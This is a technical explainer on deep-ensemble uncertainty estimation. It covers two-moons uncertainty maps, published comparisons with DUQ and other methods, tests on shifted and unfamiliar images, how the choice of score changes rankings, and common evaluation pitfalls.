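Two moons is a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents in the plane, one for each class. Because each input has only two coordinates, one picture can show an ensemble's uncertainty everywhere, including places with no training data. In most published pictures, a deep ensemble is uncertain along its decision boundary and confident elsewhere. How far this confidence counts as a failure depends on how the picture was made and on whether a model should be uncertain everywhere away from its data.

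### How to make a map

The usual data generator comes from scikit-learn, a Python library. It places points along two half-circles of radius 1,

$$(\cos t,\ \sin t) \quad\text{and}\quad \left(1-\cos t,\ \tfrac{1}{2}-\sin t\right), \qquad 0 \le t \le \pi,$$

and then shifts each point by Gaussian noise. The noise setting is the standard deviation of that shift. At their closest, the two curves are 0.5 apart, so a point midway between them is 0.25 from each. With a noise setting of 0.1, that is 2.5 standard deviations, and only about 0.6% of the points generated at the closest spot land past the middle. With a setting of 0.3, about 20% do. The classes barely overlap in the first case. In the second there is real aleatoric uncertainty between the crescents, and a correct map should show it.

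After training the members, one covers a rectangle with a fine grid, say 200 by 200 points, and computes every member's prediction at each point. Each point then gets a score, such as predictive entropy or mutual information, and the plotting software turns the 40,000 scores into colours. The training points go on top so that readers can see where the data end.

With two classes, predictive entropy is highest on the decision boundary, where the averaged probability is one half. Every two-class entropy map therefore has a ridge of maximum uncertainty along the boundary, whether the probabilities come from one network or an ensemble, and only the colour of the rest of the plane distinguishes one method from another.

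### The published maps

The best-known map is by van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), who introduced DUQ in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*. DUQ is a single network that scores an input by how far its features lie from those typical of each class. It was certain on the crescents and uncertain everywhere else, which the researchers call the ideal result. The deep ensemble was uncertain only along a diagonal line from top left to bottom right. The researchers had trained its members without L2 regularisation, a form of weight decay, to encourage them to differ.

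Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, got the same result with three members. The two papers share two authors, so this is not a fully independent replication. The single network they plotted was also uncertain only at the boundary. Tiulpin and Blaschko (2021), in *Greedy Bayesian Posterior Approximation with Deep Ensembles*, found the same pattern with eleven members. Zhang, Das and Kumar (2024), in *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, found it with a much deeper network.

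De Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Anti-Regularized Ensembles provide reliable out-of-distribution uncertainty quantification*, trained an ensemble of twenty members on only 200 points. They describe the result more mildly, saying that uncertainty stayed low in some regions away from the data, so it may have risen in others.

The table gives the settings. A dash means that the description of the experiment gives no value.

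| Study | Training points | Noise | Members | Network | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| van Amersfoort and colleagues | 1,000 | 0.1 | – | 3 layers of 20 units | Predictive entropy |
| Mukhoti and colleagues | 2,000 | 0.1 | 3 | 4 layers of 128 units, residual | Predictive entropy |
| Tiulpin and Blaschko | 300 | 0.3 | 11 | 2 layers, 128 units wide | – |
| de Mathelin and colleagues | 200 | – | 20 | 3 layers of 100 units | Entropy |
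| Zhang and colleagues | 1,000 | – | – | 12 layers of 128 units, residual | – |

"Residual" means that each layer adds its output to its input instead of replacing it.

Having too few members does not explain these maps. If each member's vote far from the data were an independent coin flip, three members would all agree a quarter of the time, so a three-member map would have patches of false certainty even with ideal diversity. Eleven members would all agree only about one time in a thousand. Tiulpin and Blaschko's ensemble was still certain away from the boundary, so its members must have been extending the boundary in similar ways.

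Tiulpin and Blaschko's map may also answer the objection that predictive entropy is the wrong score and that mutual information would reveal the missing uncertainty. They don't name the score in the figure, but they use mutual information to measure epistemic uncertainty in the rest of the paper. If they plotted it here too, switching from predictive entropy to mutual information is not enough to remove the pattern.

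### Is the data too simple?

Van Amersfoort and colleagues attribute the result to two moons being so simple and low-dimensional that the ensemble members all generalise in nearly the same way. Because their ensembles did better on photographs, they suspect that more complicated data allow members to differ more while still fitting well. Mukhoti and colleagues repeat this explanation, but neither paper tests it.

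The members do seem to generalise alike, but it is doubtful that the simplicity of the data is the reason. A smaller experiment in Mukhoti and colleagues' own appendix counts against that explanation. They trained five softmax networks on one-dimensional inputs with two classes. The data had no examples between −2 and 2, and both labels occurred near −4 and near 4. The networks disagreed strongly in the empty interval, so mutual information was high only there. Predictive entropy was high both in the interval and where the labels overlapped.

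The members disagreed in one dimension, probably because of the shape of the gap. If the classes on its two sides differ, the boundary has to fall somewhere in between, and no example fixes where. In two moons, the strip between the crescents is narrow, so the members' boundaries can't differ much there. They can differ more beyond the ends of the crescents, but there each member continues its own boundary outward, and most of the plane lies well to one side of all the boundaries.

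Tiulpin and Blaschko trained ensemble members one after another and rewarded each new one for differing from its predecessors at random points spread much more widely than the training data. With a strong enough reward, uncertainty rose with distance from the crescents. Since the data were the same, two moons does not itself force networks to agree away from the training points. Many functions fit the crescents, and ordinary training reaches only a narrow selection of them. The experiment cannot show much more than that, because a method that rewards disagreement away from the data can be expected to produce it.

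De Mathelin and colleagues also got an uncertain background from the same 200 points, by a different route. Their method enlarges each network's weights as far as the training loss allows. The result looks like evidence of diversity, but much of it may come from the score. They dropped the softmax and trained each network to output 0 for one class and 1 for the other. A single network's uncertainty is then its squared distance from the nearer label:

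$$\min\left(h(x)^2,\ (1-h(x))^2\right)$$

An output of 7 is far from both labels and scores 36. The ensemble's score averages this quantity over the members and adds their variance, so five members that all output 7 would agree perfectly and still get an uncertainty score of 36. The paper also maps a single large-weight network, which already gives a large score to a sample point away from the data.

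A direct test of the "simple data" explanation would keep the network fixed and vary the data. Zhang and colleagues come closest, because they report using the same 12-layer network for photographs, where the ensemble was among the best at detecting unfamiliar images. But that network is fully connected, and the reported 96.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is far above what such networks normally reach, so the description of the architecture may well be wrong.

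So the explanation is at best incomplete. The architecture and training procedure matter too, and they also differ between the experiments on toy data and those on photographs.

### What else could change the picture

The five maps cover a tenfold range in the number of training points, widths from 20 to 128 units, and depths from 2 to 12 layers, so the pattern evidently holds across different setups. But any two of these papers differ in several settings, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one setting. For most settings, we have reasons to expect an effect but no comparison that isolates it.

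Van Amersfoort and colleagues removed weight decay and still got a map with high uncertainty only near the decision boundary. They do not show the map with weight decay, so we can't tell whether removing it helped. Removing it can also let the weights grow larger, which makes each member more confident without changing the class it predicts. In De Mathelin and colleagues' image experiments, enlarging the weights of softmax networks gave overconfident predictions on unfamiliar inputs, so they dropped the softmax.

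More noise should widen the ridge of uncertainty along the decision boundary. When two classes are fully separable, a network can keep lowering its loss by making the transition between them steeper. Once noise makes the classes overlap, a steep transition causes large losses on the points that fall on the wrong side, so the best slope is finite. Tiulpin and Blaschko's map, at a noise setting of 0.3, suggests that a wider ridge does not by itself make the ensemble uncertain far from the data.

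**Sample size.** More training data should make the members agree more. On CIFAR-10, Mukhoti and colleagues found that the average mutual information on test images fell from 0.46 with a tenth of the training set to 0.22 with a fifth and 0.05 with all of it. But those test images resemble the training images, whereas adding points to the crescents gives no direct information about the empty parts of the plane, so the effect there could be much smaller.

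Somepalli and colleagues found that wider convolutional networks agree more with each other. This suggests that wider networks also agree more on two moons, but the toy maps are not enough to establish whether they do.

If the activation function is tanh instead of ReLU, every unit in the first hidden layer levels off at −1 or 1 along a ray, so the score gap approaches a constant and confidence can stay below 1. Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, reports that the choice of activation strongly affects the uncertainty estimates of Bayesian networks. It probably affects ensembles too, but this result doesn't establish the size or direction of the effect on two moons.

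**Initial weight scale.** In the infinite-width theory of Bobby He and colleagues, ensemble members differ by the part of their random initial function that training leaves in place. Doubling the initial function doubles this difference, if everything else stays the same. In a softmax network, which the theory does not cover, the extra difference could be hard to see wherever the trained score gap is already large.

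The DUQ model trained for 30 epochs in batches of 64, which is about 480 updates for 1,000 points. De Mathelin and colleagues' networks trained for 500 epochs in batches of 32, or about 3,500 updates. If the 2020 ensemble followed DUQ's schedule, its members may have had much gentler slopes at the boundary than De Mathelin and colleagues' networks. Longer training would make the ridge thinner and the background more certain.

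### Colour and zoom

Color schemes can also mislead readers. In the maps of van Amersfoort and colleagues and of Mukhoti and colleagues, yellow means certain and blue means uncertain. Zhang and colleagues reverse this, using yellow for uncertain and dark blue for certain. Someone who compares the figures without reading the captions may conclude that the papers found opposite results.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues also normalise the colours within each figure, so the lowest and highest scores get opposite ends of the colour scale. Suppose an ensemble's mutual information is 0.09 bits throughout the empty region and peaks at 0.9 bits on the boundary. After normalisation, the empty region is a tenth of the way up the scale, and the ensemble looks nearly certain there. A second ensemble with the same 0.09 bits in the empty region but a peak of only 0.1 looks almost maximally uncertain there.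 For two classes, predictive entropy and mutual information both lie between 0 and 1 bit, so plotting them on that fixed scale avoids the problem. This does not work for DUQ, because its score is a distance and has no equivalent in bits.

Zoom changes the apparent width of the ridge. If the score gap grows by 5 per unit of distance from the boundary, predictive entropy exceeds half a bit in a strip about 0.84 units wide. The strip fills 21% of the height of a picture that covers 4 units and 2% of one that covers 40. A tight crop can make an ensemble look uncertain by leaving out the regions where it is confident. A wide view shrinks the crescents to a dot and hides whether the ensemble is confident where it has data.

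A threshold is a useful alternative to colour. De Mathelin and colleagues drew 50 new points from the same generator, found the uncertainty score that 95% of them stayed below, and marked every location above that score as unfamiliar. This gives each method the same false-alarm rate on familiar data, whatever the units of its score. Fifty points are too few for a stable threshold, since only two or three of them lie above it, but drawing 5,000 is easy with toy data.

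A useful figure would have three panels. Two would show predictive entropy and mutual information on the same fixed colour scale, and the third would show each member's decision boundary as a line over the training points. The lines show whether the members agree in a region that looks certain or whether the colour scale hides their disagreement.

### Should a model be uncertain everywhere off the data?

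The ideal map shows low uncertainty on the crescents and high uncertainty everywhere else. Van Amersfoort and colleagues use this standard, but they also give the best argument against applying it everywhere. Suppose inputs have two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The label is the sign of $x_1$, apart from an occasional random flip, and $x_2$ has no effect, so the best classifier ignores it. Now suppose a new input has $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 1000$.

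The input is a thousand standard deviations from anything in the training set, but whether a model should flag it depends on what $x_2$ is. If the features are medical measurements, a doctor would want to know about such an extreme value. If $x_2$ is the temperature on the surface of a distant planet, the model is right to ignore it. The training data are identical in both cases, so we cannot tell from them whether the model should flag the input.

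A classifier can be penalized for being too confident or too uncertain. Suppose 5% of labels flip. If $x_2$ is irrelevant, a classifier that keeps predicting 0.95 has an average NLL of 0.20, while one that drops to 0.5 because the input is unlike the training data has an average NLL of 0.69. But if extreme values of $x_2$ reverse the label, the classifier that keeps predicting 0.95 will be confidently wrong on nearly all such inputs.

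Far from the training data, a deep ensemble's uncertainty depends on where the input lies relative to the decision boundary. Suppose training leaves each member with a small, meaningless weight on $x_2$, so that the five score gaps are proportional to $x_1 + c\,x_2$, with c equal to 0.003, −0.002, 0.001, −0.004 and 0.002. At (1, 1000), which lies almost along the boundary, the gaps are proportional to 4, −1, 2, −3 and 3, so the members vote three to two and the ensemble is very uncertain. At (1000, 1), which is equally far from the data but lies away from the boundary, the gaps are all proportional to values close to 1,000 and the ensemble is certain. The ideal map would be uncertain at both, although someone who believed that larger values of $x_1$ make the label more secure would accept the ensemble's answer at the second.

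Van Amersfoort and colleagues point out that Gaussian processes can produce the ideal map. A Gaussian process predicts from similarity to the training points and returns to its prior, the prediction it would make without data, where nothing is similar. The user chooses how quickly similarity fades. A common similarity function, also used in RBF networks, is $e^{-d^2 / (2\ell^2)}$ for two points at distance d, where $\ell$ is the length scale. Take one training point with no noise and an input at distance 1. With a length scale of 0.3, practically all of the prior variance remains at that input, while with a length scale of 3, about 11% remains. The length scale can be fitted to the data, but the return to the prior at large distances comes from the form of the similarity function and would happen with any data. A Gaussian-process map is therefore a reference only for people who accept the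 assumption that predictions should return to the prior far from the data.

Another reference is the exact Bayesian answer for the same ReLU network, which very long sampling runs can approximate. This answer need not resemble the Gaussian-process map. The overconfidence theorem of Hein and colleagues applies to each sampled network as it does to each ensemble member, so the exact answer also becomes a vote far from the data, taken over the whole posterior. If 95% of the networks drawn from the posterior assign a distant point to the upper crescent's class, the exact Bayesian probability there is about 0.95. An ensemble could therefore match a sampling reference closely, as Wilson and Izmailov's did on their one-dimensional regression problem, and still fall short of the ideal map.

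Fortini, Petrone and colleagues (2026) use a more modest standard in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference*. They study TabPFN, a network pretrained on a huge number of synthetic tables, which predicts labels for a new table without further training. They estimate its epistemic uncertainty from how much its predictions change as examples arrive one by one. They report that the results largely match what one should want. Epistemic uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate and is highest in sparse regions within the span of the data. Aleatoric uncertainty dominates near boundaries where classes overlap.

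The phrase "within the span of the data" matters. On two moons, it covers the strip between the crescents, where a deep ensemble is uncertain because its decision boundary runs through there. By this standard, the familiar map is much better than it looks. The disagreement is mostly about the area outside the crescents, where any answer depends on an assumption about how the pattern continues.

### Why toy regression looks better

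The original deep ensembles paper also includes a toy map, which looks much more encouraging. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues drew 20 points from the curve $y = x^3$, with inputs between −4 and 4, and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3. They plotted the predicted mean and a band of three standard deviations around it. Five networks trained on squared error, with uncertainty measured only by the spread of their predictions, gave a band that was much too narrow. Networks that also predicted a variance did better, and combining five of them helped most at inputs far from the data, where the band widened.

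The difference from two moons is mainly due to how disagreement is measured in each task, and the members of this ensemble need not be more diverse. Beyond the data, a ReLU network's predicted mean eventually becomes a straight line. Suppose five members pass through the curve at x = 4, where y is 64, and continue with slopes of 40, 44, 48, 52 and 56. At x = 6 they predict values from 144 to 176, with a standard deviation of 11. At x = 10 the standard deviation is 34, and it keeps growing in proportion to the distance from x = 4.

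The same five lines can also serve as score gaps in a classifier. At x = 6 every gap is at least 144, so every member gives the same class a probability indistinguishable from 1, and predictive entropy and mutual information are both effectively zero. Far from the data, classifiers disagree only if their slopes differ in sign, whereas any difference in slope makes regression predictions disagree.

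The band can widen away from the data and still be too narrow. In this example, the members' average at x = 6 is 160 and the true value is 216, an error of 56, or five of the ensemble's standard deviations. At x = 10 the error is 648, or nineteen standard deviations, because the spread grows linearly while the error grows much faster. In practice each member's predicted noise can widen the band further, but beyond the data that prediction is also an extrapolation. De Mathelin and colleagues also found that a standard ensemble could stay too certain away from the data on a toy regression problem. The cubic example is therefore good evidence that ensemble members diverge outside the data, but only weak evidence that they diverge by the right amount.

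### What a toy map can establish

A single map can refute a general claim. The two moons map, for example, shows that deep ensembles are not always uncertain on inputs far from their training data. The maps are also directly relevant to real problems with very few features, such as predicting a disease from two blood tests.

Toy maps also help find mistakes. If mutual information is zero everywhere, even along the boundary, the members probably share a random seed. If predictive entropy is high in the middle of a crescent, the members have not trained for long enough. These mistakes are much harder to spot in a table of results on photographs.

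A map is a poor guide to which method will work better on images. DUQ has the ideal map and the ensemble does not, but when Mukhoti and colleagues tested networks trained on CIFAR-10, DUQ separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 0.859, compared with 0.921 for a five-member ensemble. The large-weight ensembles of de Mathelin and colleagues looked better than the standard ensemble on two moons, but on images they were better only at detecting SVHN house numbers (0.926 against 0.909) and were worse on CIFAR-100 (0.827 against 0.864).

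Even the ideal map partly reflects tuning. Van Amersfoort and colleagues report that DUQ's accuracy on two moons barely depended on its length scale, but that its uncertainty map looked right only when the length scale was small. They could recognize the right setting because they already knew what the map should look like. Photographs have no such reference map, so for those they had to choose the length scale by validation accuracy.

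## Testing an ensemble on shifted and unfamiliar data

We can't map out where an ensemble should be uncertain about photographs, so researchers test it by scoring its predictions on chosen sets of images. The usual sets are held-out images similar to the training data, increasingly degraded versions of those images, and images of classes the ensemble never saw in training. Another test sets aside the ensemble's least certain predictions and measures its accuracy on the rest. An ensemble can do well on one of these tests and poorly on another.

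### The test procedure

The test starts with held-out examples, on which one computes the error, NLL, Brier score and calibration error of the ensemble and of each member. The fair comparison is with the average member, because picking the best member after seeing the results makes a single network look better than it is. With 1,000 test images and an error rate of 5%, random variation in which images are in the test set moves the measured error by about 0.7 percentage points. Training is also random, so a careful test trains the whole ensemble several times, and three repeats of five members means 15 networks. These results show only how good the probabilities are where training data are plentiful.

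To test dataset shift, researchers blur the same images, add noise or lower the contrast in steps, keeping the labels, and compare accuracy with mean confidence at each step. Suppose accuracy falls from 95% to 80% to 60% while mean confidence falls from 96% to 90% to 85%. The gap grows from 1 point to 10 to 25 because confidence falls much less than accuracy. Researchers use several steps because a method can stay calibrated under mild blur and fail under heavy blur. The result applies only to the kinds of damage tested.

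For unseen classes, the AUROC measures only how well a score ranks the inputs. A working system also needs a threshold, and it can raise many false alarms even when the AUROC is fairly high. Suppose one input in 100 is unfamiliar, and the threshold flags 70% of the unfamiliar inputs and 5% of the familiar ones. Out of 10,000 inputs, it flags 70 unfamiliar and 495 familiar ones, so about seven alarms in eight are false.

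The rejection test sorts the inputs by uncertainty, removes the most uncertain ones, and plots accuracy on the remainder against the share removed. Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of its test images. If its uncertainty score is unrelated to its errors, accuracy stays at 80% however many images are removed, and the area under the curve is 0.80. If the score ranks all the errors as most uncertain, accuracy reaches 100% once a fifth of the images are gone, and the area is 0.98. A classifier that is right on 90% of the images gets an area of 0.90 even if its score is unrelated to its errors. Because the area depends on both accuracy and the quality of the ranking, it needs to be read alongside the accuracy without rejection.

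### How ensembles became the default

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues ran all of these tests except the graded-shift test. Their largest held-out test was on ImageNet. Top-5 error is the share of images whose correct class is not among the five the model rates most probable.

| Networks | Top-1 error | Top-5 error | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 6.1% | 0.959 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 5.3% | 0.867 |
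| 5 | 19.1% | 4.6% | 0.809 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 4.4% | 0.789 |

Adding the second network produced about half of the total reduction in top-1 error. The drop in NLL from 0.959 to 0.809 means that the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct class rose from 0.38 to 0.45. The ImageNet experiment did not compare ensembles with other uncertainty methods because of the computation required, so it is evidence only that an ensemble beats one of its own members.

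The comparison with Monte Carlo dropout used smaller datasets. In one experiment, networks trained on MNIST digits classified images of letters in the same format. As more networks were added, the ensemble's predictive entropy on the letters rose much faster than dropout's did with the same number of passes. Dropout gave almost no entropy for some letters. The ensemble members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like the digit 1. The pattern was similar for networks trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10 photographs.

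They then mixed the digits with the letters, counted every letter as an error, and kept only predictions above a confidence threshold. With dropout, accuracy could be low even at high thresholds, while the ensemble was much more accurate. These results were persuasive, but they were presented as histograms and curves for a few pairs of datasets, and the networks were small.

Two years later, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) provided the missing graded test. It compared ensembles with dropout, variational methods, temperature scaling and plain networks on images, text and advertising data. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tests used 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five severities each. Every method's uncertainty estimates got worse as the severity rose. Temperature scaling worked well on clean and mildly corrupted images but fell behind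 on badly corrupted ones, because the temperature had been fitted to clean data. Ensembles did best on most measures, and about five members seemed to be enough. Lakshminarayanan was a co-author, so this was not a fully independent check.

Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2020), in *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision*, trained networks on computer-generated street scenes and tested them on real ones. One task was to label every pixel, and the other was to fill in a sparse depth measurement. Ensembles gave consistently more reliable uncertainty estimates than Monte Carlo dropout on both tasks. Synthetic-to-real transfer is a more natural shift than artificial blur, because nobody designed the differences between the two sets of scenes.

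Van Amersfoort and colleagues called ensembles the best current approach when they introduced DUQ, the distance-based network that produced the ideal map on two moons. Their image results look quite different from that map. The table gives the AUROC for telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones. FashionMNIST is a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

| Training data and unfamiliar data | One network | Five members | DUQ |
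|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST and MNIST | 0.843 | 0.861 | 0.955 |
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 0.906 | 0.933 | 0.927 |

At distinguishing clothing images from digits, the ensemble was only slightly better than a single network, and DUQ was far better than both. At distinguishing photographs from house numbers, the ensemble made over a quarter fewer ranking errors than the single network and did about as well as DUQ. The ensemble's failure on two moons therefore carried over to only one of the two dataset pairs. All of this early work compared the ensemble with a single network the same size as one ensemble member, so it doesn't show whether a larger network would have matched the gains.

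### Disagreement under a gradual shift

Corrupted photographs are an artificial shift of known severity. Climate simulations offer a shift closer to a real one, and forecasts can be checked against what happens later in the simulation. McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, trained ensembles of 100 networks to forecast El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. Each network received three months of ocean temperatures, ocean heat and winds, and predicted which of four equally common states the Pacific would be in during each of the next 24 months.

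McAfee and Barnes trained one ensemble on simulated data from 1850 to 1949, a second on data up to 2024, and a third on data up to 2098. They then used all three to forecast separate simulations of the whole period under strong warming. They had subtracted the average warming trend from the inputs, so the shift was mainly in how the ocean and winds vary.

The members' forecast errors grew from the early to middle part of this century, and disagreement among them began to rise around 2040. Both increases were clearly smaller in the third ensemble, a control trained on the future period. If the late-century Pacific were harder to predict in itself, error and disagreement should have risen as much in that ensemble as in the others.

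For forecasts more than about ten months ahead, average member entropy, the usual estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, fell slightly under the shift. The individual networks became a little more confident as their forecasts got worse, so monitoring only their confidence would not have revealed the problem at these ranges.

Disagreement was a good indicator that the forecasts had worsened but a poor measure of how much. It rose most for short-range forecasts, while the NLL grew proportionally more for forecasts five to ten months ahead. It rose by similar amounts whatever the initial state of the Pacific, although accuracy fell most for forecasts that began in the cold phase, La Niña. McAfee and Barnes also note that disagreement cannot reveal a change in how outcomes depend on the inputs if the inputs themselves look the same.

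### The ImageNet results of 2026

The broadest recent comparison is in *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software package for uncertainty estimation and uses it to test 23 methods. On ImageNet, every method started from a ResNet-50 network. The "near" unfamiliar images belonged to classes that are easily confused with ImageNet's own, and the "far" ones were textures and photographs of plant and animal species.

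The table gives the area under the accuracy-rejection curve and the AUROC for each group, averaged over three runs. The last two rows use the same ten trained networks. The second-to-last row measures their disagreement by mutual information. The last row measures it by the difference between the highest and lowest entropy compatible with the range of probabilities the networks give each class. The Laplace method fits a Gaussian around the weights of one trained network.

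| Method | Rejection | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| One network, temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| One network, Laplace | 0.916 | 0.785 | 0.821 |
| Ten networks, mutual information | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Ten networks, entropy range | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.828 |

The ensemble had the best rejection result of any method tested, but it was only slightly better than a single network. Averaged over all rejection rates, the error on the images kept was 6.5% for the ensemble and 7.3% for the single network. Some of that gain presumably comes from the ensemble being more accurate before it rejects anything.

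Going from one network to ten raised the result by 0.041 on far images but only 0.006 on near ones. On near images, temperature scaling improved a single network more than adding nine networks did. This can happen because rescaling the probabilities changes how images rank by entropy when there are more than two classes. Changing the score computed from the ensemble's existing networks raised the near result by 0.017, almost three times the gain from adding networks.

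The ImageNet figures probably understate the benefit of deep ensembles. All ten members started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the randomness of further training. Lion and colleagues found that networks that share their early training stay in the same loss basin and gain less from averaging, especially with many classes. On CIFAR-10, where the members started from separate random weights, the ensemble raised the near AUROC from 0.872 to 0.901 and the far AUROC from 0.912 to 0.928. The error averaged over rejection rates fell from about 0.7% to 0.3%. The datasets differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the shared weights caused the smaller gain on ImageNet.

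Hofman and colleagues find that no method performs best on every task. They recommend deep ensembles to users who need a single method for all tasks, because these were consistently among the best. On ImageNet, training took roughly 25 hours for an ensemble-based method and 3 hours for a single network. For users short of computing power, they suggest DDU, the single-network method of Mukhoti and colleagues, which measures how typical an image's internal features are. This advice is sound on CIFAR-10, where DDU scored 0.899 on near images and 0.935 on far ones, but on ImageNet it scored only 0.681 on near images, well below an ordinary network.

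### Rankings depend on the task and the score

An ensemble's rank against other methods can depend on how uncertainty is measured, even when its networks stay the same. Hofman and colleagues repeated their *probly* tests with three versions of total and epistemic uncertainty, based on the NLL, the Brier score and the error count. In the CIFAR-10 rejection test, the ensemble's result was the same to two decimal places with all three. In detecting SVHN images, its AUROC was 0.948 with mutual information (the NLL version), 0.938 with the Brier version and 0.877 with the error-count version.

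On ImageNet, choosing the Brier version of the score would have reversed the conclusion, making ensembles appear worse than a single network at near detection. With that version, the ensemble's average AUROC on near images is about 0.746, compared with 0.777 for a single network.

In *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared six epistemic scores computed from the same predictions. They used CIFAR-10, microscope slides of lymph nodes and photographs of ships. Some of the slides came from hospitals with different scanners, and some of the ship photographs had frost, fog or noise added. The table gives results for four of the scores, averaged over six types of model, including a five-member deep ensemble.

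| Score | Rejection, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 and SVHN | Ships and corrupted ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.981 | 0.766 | 0.825 |
| Entropy range | 0.976 | 0.780 | 0.793 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.982 | 0.817 | 0.851 |
| Generalized Hartley | 0.982 | 0.830 | 0.856 |

The Wasserstein score adds up how far the members' predictions lie from a central prediction. The generalized Hartley score measures how much the answer could vary within the members' probability ranges. It is calculated over every subset of the classes, so it is practical for ten classes (1,024 subsets) but infeasible for a thousand.

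As in the *probly* tests, the choice of score mattered little for rejection but a good deal for unfamiliar images. Wang and colleagues rejected cases by epistemic uncertainty, although total uncertainty is the right score for that task, so their rejection results should be read with that in mind.

Mutual information was the best of three scores in the 2025 paper by Hofman and colleagues, but here it came last on SVHN. Most of that discrepancy arises because the 2025 paper tested neither the Wasserstein nor the Hartley score. The entropy range beat mutual information on CIFAR-10 in both 2026 studies but was the worst of all six scores on the ships, so a score chosen from CIFAR-10 results could be a bad choice for a harbour camera. It is also unclear how well the averages describe deep ensembles, because they include five other types of model, among them dropout and variational networks.

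The clearest reversal is in active learning. On a synthetic tabular dataset with five classes, Hofman and colleagues averaged accuracy over successive rounds of labelling. An ensemble reached 78.3% when it chose examples by mutual information and 85.7% when it chose them by total uncertainty, while a single network given random examples reached 87.5%. On CIFAR-10 the ensemble did better, reaching 84.3% with either score, compared with 79.4% for the single network with random examples. Much of that lead came from the ensemble being a better classifier, since it did well even with random examples.

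### Common traps

Choosing settings on the OOD test set tends to inflate the reported result. Suppose a researcher tries ten versions of a method that all have a true AUROC of 0.90, and random variation in training gives the measured results a standard deviation of 0.01. The best of the ten will show about 0.915 on average. This gain of 0.015 is due entirely to luck, yet it is larger than the improvement many papers report. Picking the uncertainty score after seeing the results has the same effect.

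To avoid tuning on the test images, researchers can choose settings on familiar validation data, as van Amersfoort and colleagues did for DUQ's length scale, or on a separate set of unfamiliar images not used in the final test. The *probly* benchmark generally used the settings from the paper that introduced each method. This also avoids tuning on the test images, but it can put a method at a disadvantage on a new dataset. DUQ scored 0.902 on far images in this benchmark, below the plain network's 0.912, and an unsuitable length scale is one possible reason.

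CIFAR-10 photographs are in colour and MNIST digits are not, so a rule that flags every image without colour would separate the two almost perfectly, but it would be useless for recognising an unfamiliar animal. A few such rules, based on brightness, colour or sharpness, are worth running before crediting an ensemble for a high AUROC. Resizing can also leave visible traces, so both sets of images should go through the same processing. Hofman and colleagues warned in 2025 that the AUROC reflects how the out-of-distribution set was built as well as how good the uncertainty score is.

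The labels "near" and "far" are a rough guide to difficulty. In the *probly* results for CIFAR-10, the ensemble scored slightly lower on Places365, a far dataset of scenes (0.897), than on CIFAR-100, a near dataset (0.901). Averages can hide larger differences between datasets. The ensemble's near score on ImageNet is the average of 0.849 on one dataset and 0.717 on the other.

**Familiar objects in the unfamiliar set.** Several older OOD sets for ImageNet contained objects from ImageNet's own classes. If a tenth of the images in such a set are familiar, a perfect detector gets an AUROC of only 0.95, because it ranks that tenth no better than chance. All 5,879 images in NINCO, one of the near sets in *probly*, were inspected individually to rule this out.

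Deep ensembles separating CIFAR-10 from SVHN reached an AUROC of 0.872 in the 2025 paper by Hofman and colleagues, 0.933 in the DUQ paper and 0.948 in *probly*. The 2025 paper and *probly* used the same type of network and the same score, mutual information, yet their results differ by 0.076, nearly three times the advantage of five members over one in the DUQ paper. Differences in how long and how carefully people train the networks can apparently outweigh the effect under study. A new method therefore needs to be compared with an ensemble trained by the same people in the same way, not just with a figure copied from an older table.

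**Batch statistics.** Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each internal feature to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. During training, they use the mean and standard deviation of the current batch of images, but during testing they should use averages stored from training. In common software, a single setting switches between the two, and forgetting to change it causes no error message.

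Normalizing with batch statistics instead of the stored averages is especially harmful in OOD tests because people usually run the familiar and unfamiliar images in separate batches. Suppose a feature averages 0 on familiar images and 4 on unfamiliar ones. The stored averages preserve this difference, but with batch statistics the layer subtracts 4 from every image in an unfamiliar batch, which removes it. Batch statistics can also make a whole batch look strange when its images are nearly identical, because the layer divides by a tiny standard deviation and magnifies trivial differences.

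In both cases an image's uncertainty depends on the other images in its batch, which may be different in deployment. Running the same image in two different batches tests for this dependence. The predictions should be the same apart from rounding.

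## Comparing an ensemble with one larger network

Most tests in the previous section compared an ensemble with a single network the size of one member, so the ensemble had several times the resources. A harder test is to compare the ensemble with one larger network that uses the same resources. If that network is just as accurate, the reason to prefer the ensemble would have to be its uncertainty estimates.

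### What to hold equal

The table shows three ways to match a single network to an ensemble of four members, each with P parameters and trained on n examples.

| Held equal | The single network | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Any size that is as accurate as the ensemble | Whether the ensemble's uncertainty is better than its accuracy would predict |
| Parameters and data | 4P parameters, n examples | Which design makes better use of a fixed dataset |
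| Training computation | 2P parameters, 2n examples | Which design makes better use of a computing budget when more data are available |

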